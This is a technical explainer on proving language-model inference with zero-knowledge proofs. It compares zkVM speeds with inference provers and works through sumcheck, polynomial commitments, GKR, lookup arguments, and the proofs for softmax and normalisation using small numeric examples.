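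The most recent throughput figures in instructions per second are for OpenVM. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Yi Sun, 2026) reports 19.4 million on one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, and 964 million on 64 of them. The table applies the formula to these and other figures, all reported by the zkVMs' own makers.

| zkVM and hardware | Instructions proved per second | GPT-2, one token | 8 billion parameters, one token |
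|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt, 32-core processor | 1 million | 10 min | 11 h |
| Airbender, one H100, without recursion | 21.8 million | 28 s | 31 min |
| Airbender, one H100, with recursion | 8.5 million | 73 s | 78 min |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, one RTX 5090 | 19.4 million | 32 s | 34 min |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, 64 RTX 5090s | 964 million | 0.6 s | 41 s |

The makers chose undemanding programs. ZKsync computed Fibonacci numbers, and Sun used CoreMark, a benchmark for small embedded processors. Both handle very little data, whereas a transformer reads gigabytes of weights. Ethereum blocks are a more realistic test. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports that a block in a Succinct demonstration took over 600 million RISC-V cycles. One GPT-2 token takes about as many. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that OpenVM 2.1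 Preview proves Ethereum blocks in 5.0 seconds on average with four RTX 5090s. That is 20 seconds of GPU time, which suggests that the estimate for GPT-2 is of the right order of magnitude, although block sizes vary and block provers use special circuits for hashing.

The formula leaves out softmax, the comparison of queries with keys, and the hashing of the weights. But a carefully written program can keep a weight in a register and use it for several tokens, which brings k closer to two (one multiplication and one addition). Even at k = 2, the 8-billion-parameter model would take 12 minutes per token at Airbender's higher speed.

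Processing many tokens at once saves little beyond this, because each multiply-add still needs its own rows. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200 require 1,199 positions. At 31 minutes each, they would take about 25 days on one H100, or 14 hours on the cluster of 64 GPUs.

Inference provers are much faster than zkVMs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100, an older GPU than the H100. That is 0.39 seconds per token. The formula gives 50 minutes per token for a zkVM, over 7,000 times as long.

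zkVMs are improving quickly. Ethproofs (2025), which tracks proofs of Ethereum blocks, saw their cost fall fifteenfold in nine months. From OpenVM 2.0 Beta to 2.1 Preview, the average time for the same 7,200 blocks on 16 GPUs fell from 4.7 to 2.4 seconds. Sun attributes much of the latest gain to a faster way of running the program before proving it, and advises against using the preview in production. If a transformer benefited equally, the 34 minutes would become about 18. Another fifteenfold reduction would still leave a gap of several hundred times to zkLLM, whose figures date from 2024.

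### Precompiles

zkVM developers usually deal with a slow operation by adding a precompile, a special circuit that the program can call. The program puts the inputs in memory and executes a call instruction. The main trace records the call, while a separate table with its own equations proves the operation. The memory check connects them, because the precompile reads its inputs from the program's memory and writes its result there.

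OpenVM has extensions for hash functions, 256-bit integers and modular arithmetic, and developers can add their own. Succinct's *Introducing SP1* says SP1's precompile system can accelerate almost any bottleneck.

For a transformer, a precompile could calculate a whole dot product (the sum of products that gives one entry of a matrix product). This would remove the separate rows for multiplying, adding and updating addresses, but the weights and activations would still pass through the memory check every time the program used them. A precompile for whole matrix products could read each matrix once and prove the result with sumcheck. The zkVM would then contain an inference prover, and the processor would only coordinate it.

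New circuits can also introduce mistakes. Succinct says in *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* that it has formally verified, or mathematically proved correct, all of SP1 Hypercube's RISC-V constraints. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, finds that most precompiles in every zkVM remain unverified. Moving the matrix products into a precompile would therefore move most of the computation out of the best-checked part of the system.

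### A zkVM with native floating point

The estimate assumes an integer version of the model. SP1, for example, has no floating-point instructions, so a program that keeps the model's floating-point format has to emulate each operation with integer instructions. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives a figure of about 1,000 RISC-V cycles per multiply-add for this emulation. With k = 1,000, Airbender would take more than four days to prove one token of the 8-billion-parameter model.

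One proposed zkVM has precompiles for BF16 and FP32, the 16-bit and 32-bit formats common in training. The main precompile splits each number into its sign, exponent and mantissa (its significant digits), and checks with integer equations that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. Each multiply-add would take about 90 constraints, by the proposal's estimate. For activation functions, a table can list the result for all 65,536 possible BF16 inputs.

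Under the proposal, a developer training a model would commit to the data, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines as independent evidence. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would repeat it on GPUs and give the results to the zkVM, which would check them against the hashes. The proof would apply to the floating-point operations the hardware actually performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider an integer version of the model acceptable for inference but not for training.

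The zkVM recalculates only a random sample of entries from each matrix product. A shortcut for checking the entire product won't work because it compares sums taken in different orders, and floating-point rounding can make those sums differ. With 4,605 samples, someone who falsifies at least 1% of the entries has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of escaping detection. But if only one entry is false in a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix, one of the examples used, the sample would include it only about once in 7,300 audits. The published hashes and network records provide some further protection, but a customer who wants proof of one exact reply needs every entry to be right.

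Sampling also accounts for most of the reduction in work, cutting it about 7,300-fold for that matrix. The precompile cuts it about elevenfold by their own estimate, which counts a processor cycle and a constraint as equal amounts of work. Without sampling, one GPU would need about eight days to check every multiply-add for a single token of an 8-billion-parameter model, based on their figures.

Few of the figures are measurements. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much training slows down when every run has to give bit-identical results. On eight H100s, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with 8,192. They projected the speed of the proof system by assuming 90 constraints per multiply-add (plausibly 50 to 150) and a million constraints per second on each GPU. On those assumptions, a sampled proof of one training step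 of Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, but say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of native floating-point backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust the weights) for a full language model.

### Jolt Atlas

*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) keeps Jolt's lookups and sumcheck but removes the processor. It takes a model in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks as graphs of tensor operations. One operation can be a whole matrix product, which the prover handles as a single relation between polynomials. There are no registers, and the prover knows in advance which tensors each operation will read and write, so checking memory is much simpler. Lookup tables handle functions such as softmax. In the terms used here, Jolt Atlas is an inference prover, not a zkVM.

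Jolt Atlas proved nanoGPT, a toy model with about 250,000 parameters, in 14 seconds on a MacBook Pro with an M3 chip and 16 GB of memory. EZKL, an older system for ONNX models, took 237 seconds in its developers' own benchmark, which may have used a different machine. Jolt Atlas took about 38 seconds to prove GPT-2, including about 16 seconds for sumcheck.

Ordinary Jolt proves about 500,000 cycles per second on a MacBook, so by the formula above it would need 21 minutes to prove one GPT-2 token. Jolt Atlas took 38 seconds, which is over 30 times as fast even if that proof covered only one token. The Jolt Atlas paper does not give the sequence length, and the advantage would be larger for a longer input.

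Some of this speed comes from changing the model. To keep the lookup tables small, Jolt Atlas divides the input of certain activation functions by 4 and does not correct for this afterwards. This can change the result a lot when the input is near zero. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, but tanh(0.25) is 0.24. Benno and colleagues argue that the result seldom changes much, because these functions are nearly flat over most of their range. They report differences of up to 55 units on a scale where 128 represents 1, and call this acceptable for most inference tasks. A customer would receive a valid proof about a modified GPT-2, whose answers could differ from the original's.

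### The program around the model

An agent also runs a good deal of ordinary code to parse the model's reply, check a requested payment against a spending limit, call tools and validate the results. This code has many branches and few multiplications, and it changes often. With a zkVM, a developer who revises a spending rule only has to recompile the program and register a new code commitment. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) uses a zkVM because it can run existing programs with minimal modification while keeping some inputs private.

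zkVMs are fast enough for small policy checks. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (Sun, 2026) compares the zkVM's speed of 139 million instructions per second on 16 GPUs to that of an embedded processor, and suggests verifiable AI as one application. An embedded processor is far too slow for a large language model but can easily check a payment. At the speed of OpenVM 2.0 Beta on one GPU, a policy check of 10 million instructions would take about half a second, plus fixed overhead, which probably accounted for most of the 15 seconds that the face comparison in Binding Agent ID took.

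A developer can prove the forward pass with an inference prover, as long as the zkVM program verifies the resulting proof and checks that it covers the tokens the program parses.

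## How is a matrix multiplication proved without repeating it?

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in a forward pass, so an inference prover has to prove them efficiently. Let A be an a × n matrix with one row per token position, and let W be an n × b weight matrix. Each entry of the product Y = AW is a sum of n products, so computing Y takes a·n·b multiplications, and a naive arithmetic circuit uses one constraint for each. In Qwen2.5-32B, one weight matrix widens vectors from 5,120 numbers to 27,648. Applying it to a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply takes 1.7 × 10¹¹ multiplications, although A, W and Y together have only 181 million entries.

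Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* describes a test that Freivalds published in 1979. To check a claimed product Y = AW, the verifier picks a random vector v and compares A(Wv) with Yv. This needs only matrix-vector products, which take about one multiplication per matrix entry, and if Y is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. But the verifier needs all three matrices, and a customer does not have the weights W. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives a protocol that requires only slightly more work from the prover and works better when matrix products are steps in a longer computation.

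### Matrices as polynomials

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With rows and columns numbered from 0, the prover can encode A as a polynomial:

A(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)·1 + (1−x)y·2 + x(1−y)·3 + xy·4.

When x and y are each 0 or 1, three of the four terms are zero and the polynomial gives one entry of the matrix, such as A(1, 0) = 3. The polynomial is multilinear (no variable has a power above one), and it is the only multilinear polynomial that matches these entries. A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of its row and column numbers, so 1,024 rows need ten variables. If a dimension isn't a power of two, the prover pads the matrix with zeros.

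The polynomial also has values at points that don't correspond to any entry, and the check uses these. The verifier picks random values r and s and asks whether

Y(r, s) = Σₖ A(r, k)·W(k, s),

where k runs over the inner dimension. For a correct product, this equation holds at every r and s. Both sides are multilinear in r and s, and they agree whenever r and s are row and column numbers, because there the equation is just the definition of matrix multiplication.

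Take r = 2 and s = 3. Setting x = 2 gives the first row of A a weight of 1 − 2 = −1 and the second row a weight of 2, so

A(2, ·) = −1·(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6).

The columns of W get the weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3:

W(·, 3) = −2·(5, 7) + 3·(6, 8) = (8, 10).

The sum is 5·8 + 6·10 = 40 + 60 = 100. Combining the rows of Y gives −1·(19, 22) + 2·(43, 50) = (67, 78), and then combining the columns gives −2·67 + 3·78 = 100, which matches the sum.

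If a dishonest prover changes the entry 19 to 20, Y(2, 3) rises by (1−2)(1−3) = 2 to 102, and the check fails.

### Sumcheck

The sum over k still has n terms, and calculating them requires a whole row of combined activations and a whole column of combined weights. Sumcheck reduces the sum to a single term at a random point. In the example, the prover replaces k with a variable X and sends the polynomial

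g(X) = A(2, X)·W(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks a random challenge, say X = 4. The polynomial gives g(4) = 40 + 72 + 32 = 144, which matches the product from the matrices, A(2, 4)·W(4, 3) = 9·16 = 144.

A prover who claimed 102 would need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 102. One candidate is 42 + 16X + 2X², which agrees with the true polynomial only at X = 1. At X = 4 it gives 138 instead of 144, so the verifier rejects it.

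Longer sums take more rounds, and each round halves the number of terms. Suppose the two vectors are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 0, 1, 5), whose products add up to 25. The prover blends the first half of each vector into the second half, which gives (1 + 2X, 2 + 2X) and (2 − X, 5X), and sends

g₁(X) = (1 + 2X)(2 − X) + (2 + 2X)·5X = 2 + 13X + 8X².

Here the first halves of the vectors contribute g₁(0) = 2 and the second halves contribute g₁(1) = 23. If the challenge is 2, the vectors shrink to (5, 6) and (0, 10), and the new claim is that their products add up to g₁(2) = 60, which they do. The next round reduces these two terms to one. An inner dimension of 8,192 takes 13 rounds.

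### The chance of missing an error

Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime or in an extension field. Let N be the number of field elements from which the verifier draws its challenges. A wrong Y can escape detection at two stages.

A wrong Y can escape detection if Y(r, s) happens to be right at the random point. In the example, an error e in the top-left entry changes Y(r, s) by e(1−r)(1−s), which is zero only if r or s is 1, so the probability is below 2/N. For larger matrices, the bound comes from fixing the variables of the error polynomial one at a time. Since the polynomial is linear in each variable, at most one of the N possible values can turn a nonzero polynomial into zero. With log₂a + log₂b variables, the chance that a wrong Y escapes is at most (log₂a + log₂b)/N.

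It can also escape during sumcheck, if a false round polynomial meets the true one at the challenge. The round polynomials are quadratic, so each round adds at most 2/N. The total is

error ≤ (log₂a + log₂b + 2·log₂n) / N.

For the 2 × 2 example modulo 97, this is 4/97, or about 4 per cent. For the Qwen product, padded to dimensions of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, it is 52/N. With Sable's extension field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, that is less than 2⁻¹¹⁸, and the total for 10,000 such products is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

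These bounds hold only if the prover fixes its claims before it learns the challenges. Wang's adaptation of DeepSeek-V3 uses a related check, which multiplies the entries of Y by successive powers of a random number z and adds the results. In the example, this gives 19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³. The check reduces the number of constraints from a·n·b to roughly an + nb. Wang also proposes to prove the weight side once and reuse that proof in later multiplications, but the weight side depends on z, so reuse means keeping a z that the prover already knows. If z = 10, the prover could change 19 to 29 and 22 to 21 without changing the total. Reuse is therefore safe only if something else stops the prover from fitting Y to a known z.

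### What it costs

The prover already multiplies the matrices to run the model. To prove the product, it first combines the rows of A and the columns of W at the random point, which takes about an + nb extra multiplications, as Worldcoin's *Matrix Multiplication Layer* explains for a working prover. It then runs sumcheck on two vectors of length n that halve every round, so the total work across the rounds is proportional to n. For the Qwen product, the proof adds 148 million multiplications, less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.7 × 10¹¹ in the product itself.

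| Method | Prover's work beyond the product | Verifier's work | Does the verifier need W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive circuit | Proving a·n·b constraints | Depends on the proof system | No, if the proof system commits to W |
| Freivalds' test | None | About an + nb + ab | Yes |
| Sumcheck, public matrices | About an + nb | About an + nb + ab | Yes |
| Sumcheck, committed W | About an + nb, plus opening the commitment | About log₂n short steps, plus checking the opening and the claims about A and Y | No |

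For square matrices, Thaler puts the prover's total time at T(n) + O(n²), where T(n) is the running time of whichever multiplication algorithm the prover uses. In measurements from the Georgetown University slides, a simple program took 2.17 seconds to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the proof added 0.03 seconds, and the verifier took 0.09 seconds. At 2,048 × 2,048, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13, so the overhead fell from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent. The messages took up 264 bytes for the smaller matrices and 288 bytes for the larger ones.

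These percentages don't apply to a language model on a GPU. The simple program did about half a billion multiplications per second, while a data-centre GPU running a quantised model does hundreds of trillions. The prover's extra multiplications are in a finite field, and GPUs do these much less efficiently than 8-bit integer multiplications. The measurements also leave out the work of committing to the weights.

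Combining the columns of W takes nb multiplications, regardless of the number of token positions. For a single token, that is as much work as computing the product itself, but a pass over 1,199 positions does it only once. This is a strong reason to prove a finished reply in one pass rather than token by token.

Specialised methods for matrix products have made proving much faster in practice, although published comparisons rarely isolate their effect. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving GPT-2 about 185 times as fast as ZKML, an earlier system that compiles models into general-purpose circuits. Part of that speedup comes from better proofs for nonlinear layers and more parallel work.

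### Tying the last evaluation to the weight commitment

At the end of the example, the verifier needs the value of W(4, 3), which is 16. It could calculate this if it had the weights. If it accepted the prover's value unchecked, the check would be worthless, because the prover that sent the false polynomial could still pass. That prover had to match the value 138 at X = 4. Modulo 97, it could do so by claiming that W(4, 3) is 80, since 9·80 and 138 leave the same remainder.

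An ordinary hash of the weights file doesn't solve this problem, because the verifier would need the whole file to check any value of the polynomial. A polynomial commitment is a short fingerprint that also supports proofs about single evaluations. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, define it by three operations:

- Commit(W) → C produces the commitment.
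- Open(W, p) → (v, π) calculates the value v of the polynomial at a point p and a proof π that v is correct.
- VerifyEval(C, p, v, π) → 1 or 0 accepts or rejects.

When sumcheck ends at the point (4, 3), the prover sends the value 16 with an opening proof, and the verifier checks both against the published commitment C. A prover that had used other weights would have to open C to a value the committed polynomial doesn't have at that point. The same commitment works for all later requests, but each request needs a new opening because it ends at a new random point.

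### Elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments

KZG, the best-known commitment based on elliptic curves, begins with a trusted setup. Someone picks a secret point τ, publishes a long table of curve points calculated from it and deletes τ. The provider uses the table to calculate the polynomial's value at τ in encrypted form, as a single curve point, without learning τ. Anyone who kept τ could open commitments to false values, so users must trust whoever ran the setup.

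KZG openings are small. In the version that Liang and colleagues implemented, an opening for a table of 2^m entries takes 32 + 48m bytes, so an opening for the Qwen matrix, padded to 2²⁸ entries, would take 1,376 bytes. The setup is far larger. Its main tables hold 2^(m+1) − 1 curve points, or about 26 GB for this matrix at 48 bytes per point. Matrices of the same size can share one setup. Liang and colleagues describe their version as experimental and recommend an audited scheme for production.

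Inner-product commitments also use elliptic curves but need no trusted setup. Their proofs are typically 1.5 to 3 KB, according to zkSecurity, but the verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the polynomial. This is a serious drawback for a matrix with 142 million weights.

In a hash-based commitment, the provider extends the table of weights with an error-correcting code and hashes the resulting encoding in a tree. The code ensures that two different tables produce encodings that differ in many places. To open the commitment, the prover sends random combinations of the data, and the verifier compares them with the committed encoding at random positions. Christos Skatharoudis (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, notes that these schemes need no trusted setup and rely only on a hash function for which nobody can find collisions.

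| | KZG | Inner-product | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted setup | Yes | No | No |
| Size of one opening | About 1.4 KB for 2²⁸ entries | 1.5–3 KB | Tens of kilobytes to megabytes |
| Verifier's work | A few dozen curve pairings at most | Proportional to the table | Mostly hashing; small in recent schemes |
| Committing to the weights | Slower, with curve arithmetic for every entry | Slower, with curve arithmetic for every entry | Faster, with hashing and small-field arithmetic |
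| Known quantum attack | Yes | Yes | No |

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve schemes by solving the mathematical problem they depend on. An attacker could then forge openings for commitments published years earlier, so an old proof would be convincing evidence only if its owner could show that it existed before such computers did. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), FlashProve relies on the hash function BLAKE2 rather than elliptic curves and runs about 2,000 sumchecks per inference.

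Speed depends partly on the field. Curve-based commitments require a field of roughly 250 bits, like the one in zkLLM, whereas hash-based ones also work with small primes like Sable's. a16z crypto's *A technical FAQ on Lasso, Jolt, and recent advancements in SNARK design* says curve-based commitments are faster when a proof has to use the curve's field anyway, for example to prove statements about elliptic-curve cryptography. A quantised language model doesn't need that field, but its small weights do make curve-based commitments faster to compute, because multiplying a curve point by an 8-bit number takes far fewer steps than multiplying by a 250-bit one.

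With a small prime, the challenges still have to come from a large extension field, where each multiplication takes several times as much computation as in the small field. Bagad, Domb and Thaler, in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, reduce the prover's work by rearranging its calculation so that most multiplications stay in the small field, even though the total number of multiplications rises.

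In hash-based schemes, the number of positions the verifier must inspect depends on how likely each one is to expose a false encoding. Nearly all deployed systems chose that number based on unproven conjectures, and mathematicians disproved the strongest versions of these in late 2025. Skatharoudis describes the practical effect as modest, since a weaker, proven bound still holds. Systems that switch to that bound must inspect more positions, which makes their proofs somewhat larger.

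### GKR: from the output back to the input

The verifier can check the value of W(4, 3) against the commitment, which leaves the claim that A(2, 4) = 9. If A is the model's input, the verifier can calculate A(2, 4) itself. In a deep network, A is usually the output of an earlier layer, and the verifier has never seen it. But A(2, 4) = 9 has the same form as the original claim, Y(2, 3) = 100, so the verifier can check it the same way, one layer further back.

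Suppose A is itself the product of an input B, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and weights V, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). At the point (2, 4), the rows of B combine to (1, 2) and the columns of V to (5, 2), so A(2, 4) = 1·5 + 2·2 = 9. The prover sends the polynomial (1 + X)(5 − 3X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 4, which add up to 9. If the next challenge is 3, the polynomial equals −16, and the remaining claims are B(2, 3) = 4 and V(3, 4) = −4, whose product is −16. The verifier calculates B(2, 3) from the public input and checks V(3, 4) against the weight commitment. This verifies both layers without the prover sending or committing to A.

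GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, uses this chaining to prove any computation expressed as a layered arithmetic circuit. It starts with a claim about the output and uses sumcheck to turn claims about each layer into claims about the layer before, until it reaches the input. The verifier's work grows with the size of the input and the number of layers, but only logarithmically with the size of the circuit.

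Operations in a transformer often share inputs. For example, the query, key and value matrices all multiply the same normalised vectors, so working backwards produces three claims about those vectors at different points. The verifier combines the claims using random coefficients, and one more sumcheck reduces them to a single claim. In attention, the product of queries and keys contains no stored weights, so both resulting claims must be traced back through earlier steps.

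GKR's prover was originally far too slow. Thaler reports that a naive implementation takes time at least proportional to S³, where S is the circuit's size, and that Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler had reduced this to S·log S. For circuits with regular wiring, Thaler then reduced it to a constant multiple of S. His prover ran 200 to 250 times as fast as their prover and took less than ten times as long as a program that only evaluated the circuit. His special protocol for matrix products adds even less work, proportional to the number of matrix entries rather than the number of multiplications.

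*GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, a post from a developer at Inference Labs, says GKR commits only to inputs and outputs. It cites an estimate by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, that this can reduce proving overhead from about 100 times to under 15 times. If a language model's weights are private, they need commitments too. GKR's chain of checks also works only for steps that are low-degree polynomials. Softmax, normalisation and rounding are not, so provers usually have to commit to additional values to prove them.

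Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model. Their transformers replace softmax attention and the curved activation functions with polynomials, and take the normalisation scaling factors as public inputs. GKR then covers everything else in each block. But the proof doesn't show that these factors are correct, and some of the remaining checks depend on a separate worker who must not collude with the prover. Liang and colleagues say their experiments do not amount to end-to-end verified inference. In DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues keep the architectures of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 and combine sumcheck with lookup arguments, which prove that values appear in a fixed table.

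## How are softmax, normalisation and rounding proved?

Sumcheck handles the additions and multiplications in a forward pass. The remaining steps need division, square roots, exponentials and comparisons, and a finite field has no useful version of these. Modulo 97, 7 divided by 2 is 52, because 2·52 = 104 wraps around to 7. A square root of 2 is 14, because 14² = 196 wraps around to 2. Comparison fails because −2 and 95 are the same element, but only 95 is larger than 3. A polynomial can approximate the exponential function only over a limited range, and a close approximation needs a high degree, which adds work to sumcheck. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren et al., 2026) attributes much of the computation, memory use and lost precision in proofs of inference to these operations and to the need to represent real numbers in a field.

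Most systems therefore have the prover compute such functions in ordinary arithmetic rather than in the field, and commit to the result. The proof then only has to show that the result is right, which usually takes a multiplication and a check that certain numbers appear in a fixed list.

### Converting the model to integers

Before any proving, someone has to convert the model's floating-point numbers to integers. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, compare ways of doing this across nine language models. The basic method divides every number in a matrix X by a scale c and rounds the result to a b-bit integer, where

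c = max|X| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

If the largest number is 6.35 and b = 8, then c = 6.35/127 = 0.05. The number 1.234 becomes 25, which stands for 1.25.

The product of two such integers is in units of 0.05² = 0.0025. Without rescaling, the numbers would grow with every layer until they wrapped around. Rescaling involves rounding, so rounding is one of the most common operations in the proof. Sable's scales are all powers of two, so it rescales by dividing by 2^s and rounding.

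Yoon and colleagues fix the scales in advance using sample text, because choosing them during the run adds to the proof. Sable nevertheless chooses a scale for each token's vector at run time, taking the smallest power of two that makes the vector fit in 8 bits. The prover shows that this power is the smallest by pointing to one number in the vector that would not fit in 8 bits with the next smaller power.

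### Rounding and range checks

To divide x by 2^s, the prover supplies a quotient y and a remainder r and proves that

x = y·2^s + r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 2^s − 1.

For x = 1234 and s = 8, the quotient is 4 and the remainder is 210, since 4·256 + 210 = 1234. Without the condition on r, the prover could claim a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 466. This method always rounds down. To round to the nearest integer, the system first adds half of 2^s. In this example, that gives 1234 + 128 = 1362 = 5·256 + 82, so the quotient is 5.

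The quotient also needs a bound, because the equation holds only modulo p. Dividing 13 by 4 should give 3 with remainder 1, but modulo 97, a quotient of 76 with remainder 0 also satisfies the equation, since 4·76 = 304 wraps around to 13. If the quotient must be below 24, four times the quotient plus the remainder is at most 95, so it cannot wrap around and only the correct answer satisfies the equation.

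A prover can show that r lies between 0 and 255 by committing to its eight binary digits. Each digit b must satisfy b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and the digits must combine to give r. This adds eight committed values to every rounding. Checking r against a table of allowed values takes less work. In Sable, a single lookup can check any range of up to 24 bits. According to Solberg, a typical rounding needs one committed value and two lookups, one for the remainder and one for the quotient.

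Range checks also handle comparisons. To prove that a is at least b, the prover shows that a − b lies between 0 and some limit far below p. Under greedy decoding, Sable's prover does this 152,064 times for each generated token of Qwen2.5-32B, comparing the chosen token's score with every score in the vocabulary.

### Lookup arguments

Suppose the fixed table in a lookup argument contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover has looked up the values 1, 3 and 1. It counts how often it used each table entry, which gives 0, 2, 0 and 1. LogUp, a lookup argument that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, relies on the identity

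Σ 1/(X − a) = Σ m/(X − t).

The left side sums over the looked-up values a, and the right side sums over the table entries t with their counts m. In the example, both sides are 2/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3). If one of the values were 5, the left side would contain 1/(X − 5), and no choice of counts could produce that term on the right.

The verifier tests the identity at a random point. Modulo 97 with X = 10, 1/9 is 54 and 1/7 is 14, so both sides equal 2·54 + 14 = 122, which wraps around to 25. If the prover replaces one of the 1s with a 5, the left side becomes 54 + 14 + 39 = 107, which wraps around to 10 instead of 25. As in other random checks, the prover must commit to the values and the counts before it learns X.

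The two sums can have billions of terms. In zkLLM, the prover commits to all the fractions in these sums and proves their total with sumcheck. Sable's prover adds the fractions in pairs and proves the additions with GKR, which avoids committing to the fractions.

The lookup table for a function holds input-output pairs. A random number ρ merges each pair into a single value, input + ρ·output, and the same identity shows that every pair being looked up is in the table. This works for any function of one variable that doesn't have too many possible inputs.

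LogUp can fail if the list has more entries than the field has elements. For example, 97 copies of the false value 5 would contribute 97/(X − 5), which is zero modulo 97, so the test would not detect them. Solberg's proof for one sequence of 16,384 tokens uses 7.2 × 10¹¹ lookups, over 300 times the size of the prime. The prover therefore splits them into 726 groups and keeps separate counts for each.

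### Softmax

Each softmax output depends on a whole row of attention scores, and there are too many possible rows to list in a table. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found a way to avoid needing such a table in zkLLM.

Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. The prover subtracts ẑ = ln(Σ exp(zⱼ)), which makes the exponentials of the shifted scores sum to 1, so no division is needed. It then splits each shifted score into digits and uses the rule exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b) to look up each digit separately.

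For scores of 2, 1 and 0, ignoring the division by √d, ẑ is 2.4076, which rounds to 2.41. Subtracting 2.41 from each score gives −41, −141 and −241 in hundredths. 141 is 8·16 + 13, so its base-16 digits are 8 and 13. One table lists exp(−0.16k) for the first digit k, and the other lists exp(−0.01k) for the second.

| Score | Shifted score, in hundredths | Digits | Values looked up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
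| 2 | −41 | 2, 9 | 0.726 and 0.914 | 0.664 |
| 1 | −141 | 8, 13 | 0.278 and 0.878 | 0.244 |
| 0 | −241 | 15, 1 | 0.091 and 0.990 | 0.090 |

zkLLM stores its table entries as scaled integers. Splitting an input across several small tables saves more as the input gets larger. For a 24-bit score, three tables of 256 entries replace one table of 16.8 million. The highest digits need only a table of zeros and ones, because any nonzero value there makes the exponential almost zero. The lowest digits barely change the result, so the system treats their exponentials as 1 and checks only their range. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more general method that splits inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and also covers GELU, sigmoid and normalisation.

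zkLLM does not prove that ẑ is the correct logarithm. Instead, the prover adds up each row of results and shows that the total is close enough to 1. The total in the example is 0.998. A shift of 2.40 instead of 2.41 would give 1.008, so with a tolerance of 1% either would pass. A dishonest prover could use this freedom to change the attention fractions slightly.

Sable's softmax has only one acceptable result. The prover subtracts each score in the row from the highest one and looks up the difference in a table of 2²³ exponentials whose inputs start at zero. If the claimed maximum were too low, some difference would be negative and would not be in the table. The prover also has to show which score in the row equals the claimed maximum, which would be impossible if the maximum were too high. The prover then adds up the exponentials and uses another table to divide by the total.

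Sun and colleagues reported proving times under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reran zkLLM's public code on Llama-2-7B with an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. Proving took 388.3 seconds and verification 2.36 seconds. The 183 kB proof size they give comes from the original paper.

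### Normalisation

To normalise a vector, the prover sums its squared entries, computes a scaling factor from the sum and multiplies the vector by that factor. Sumcheck can prove the sum and the multiplication. The factor is an inverse square root, which the prover looks up in a table once per vector.

The sum of squares can be tiny for one token and enormous for another, so it is hard to choose a table. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found values from 0 to about 65,461. A table with 65,536 evenly spaced entries has a step of almost 1 over that range, and 66% of the inputs fell on the entry for zero. In their simulation, using 16-bit tables for all the nonlinear functions made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 1,500 times as high. Increasing only the normalisation table to 24 bits brought perplexity back to within 0.2% of its value without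 tables. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B had the same problem, and the same change fixed it.

Making every table this large would slow down proving. When Yoon and colleagues proved GPT-2 with DeepProve, it took 102 to 105 seconds with 8-bit or 16-bit tables for softmax and GELU (GPT-2's activation function), and 266 seconds with 24-bit tables.

Solberg avoids the problem by writing the sum of squares in a form like scientific notation. For example, 130,050 is 4·32,512 + 2. The prover looks up only the leading part, here 32,512, which always lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, and accounts for the factor of 4 separately. A table of 49,152 entries then gives about the same relative precision for small and large sums.

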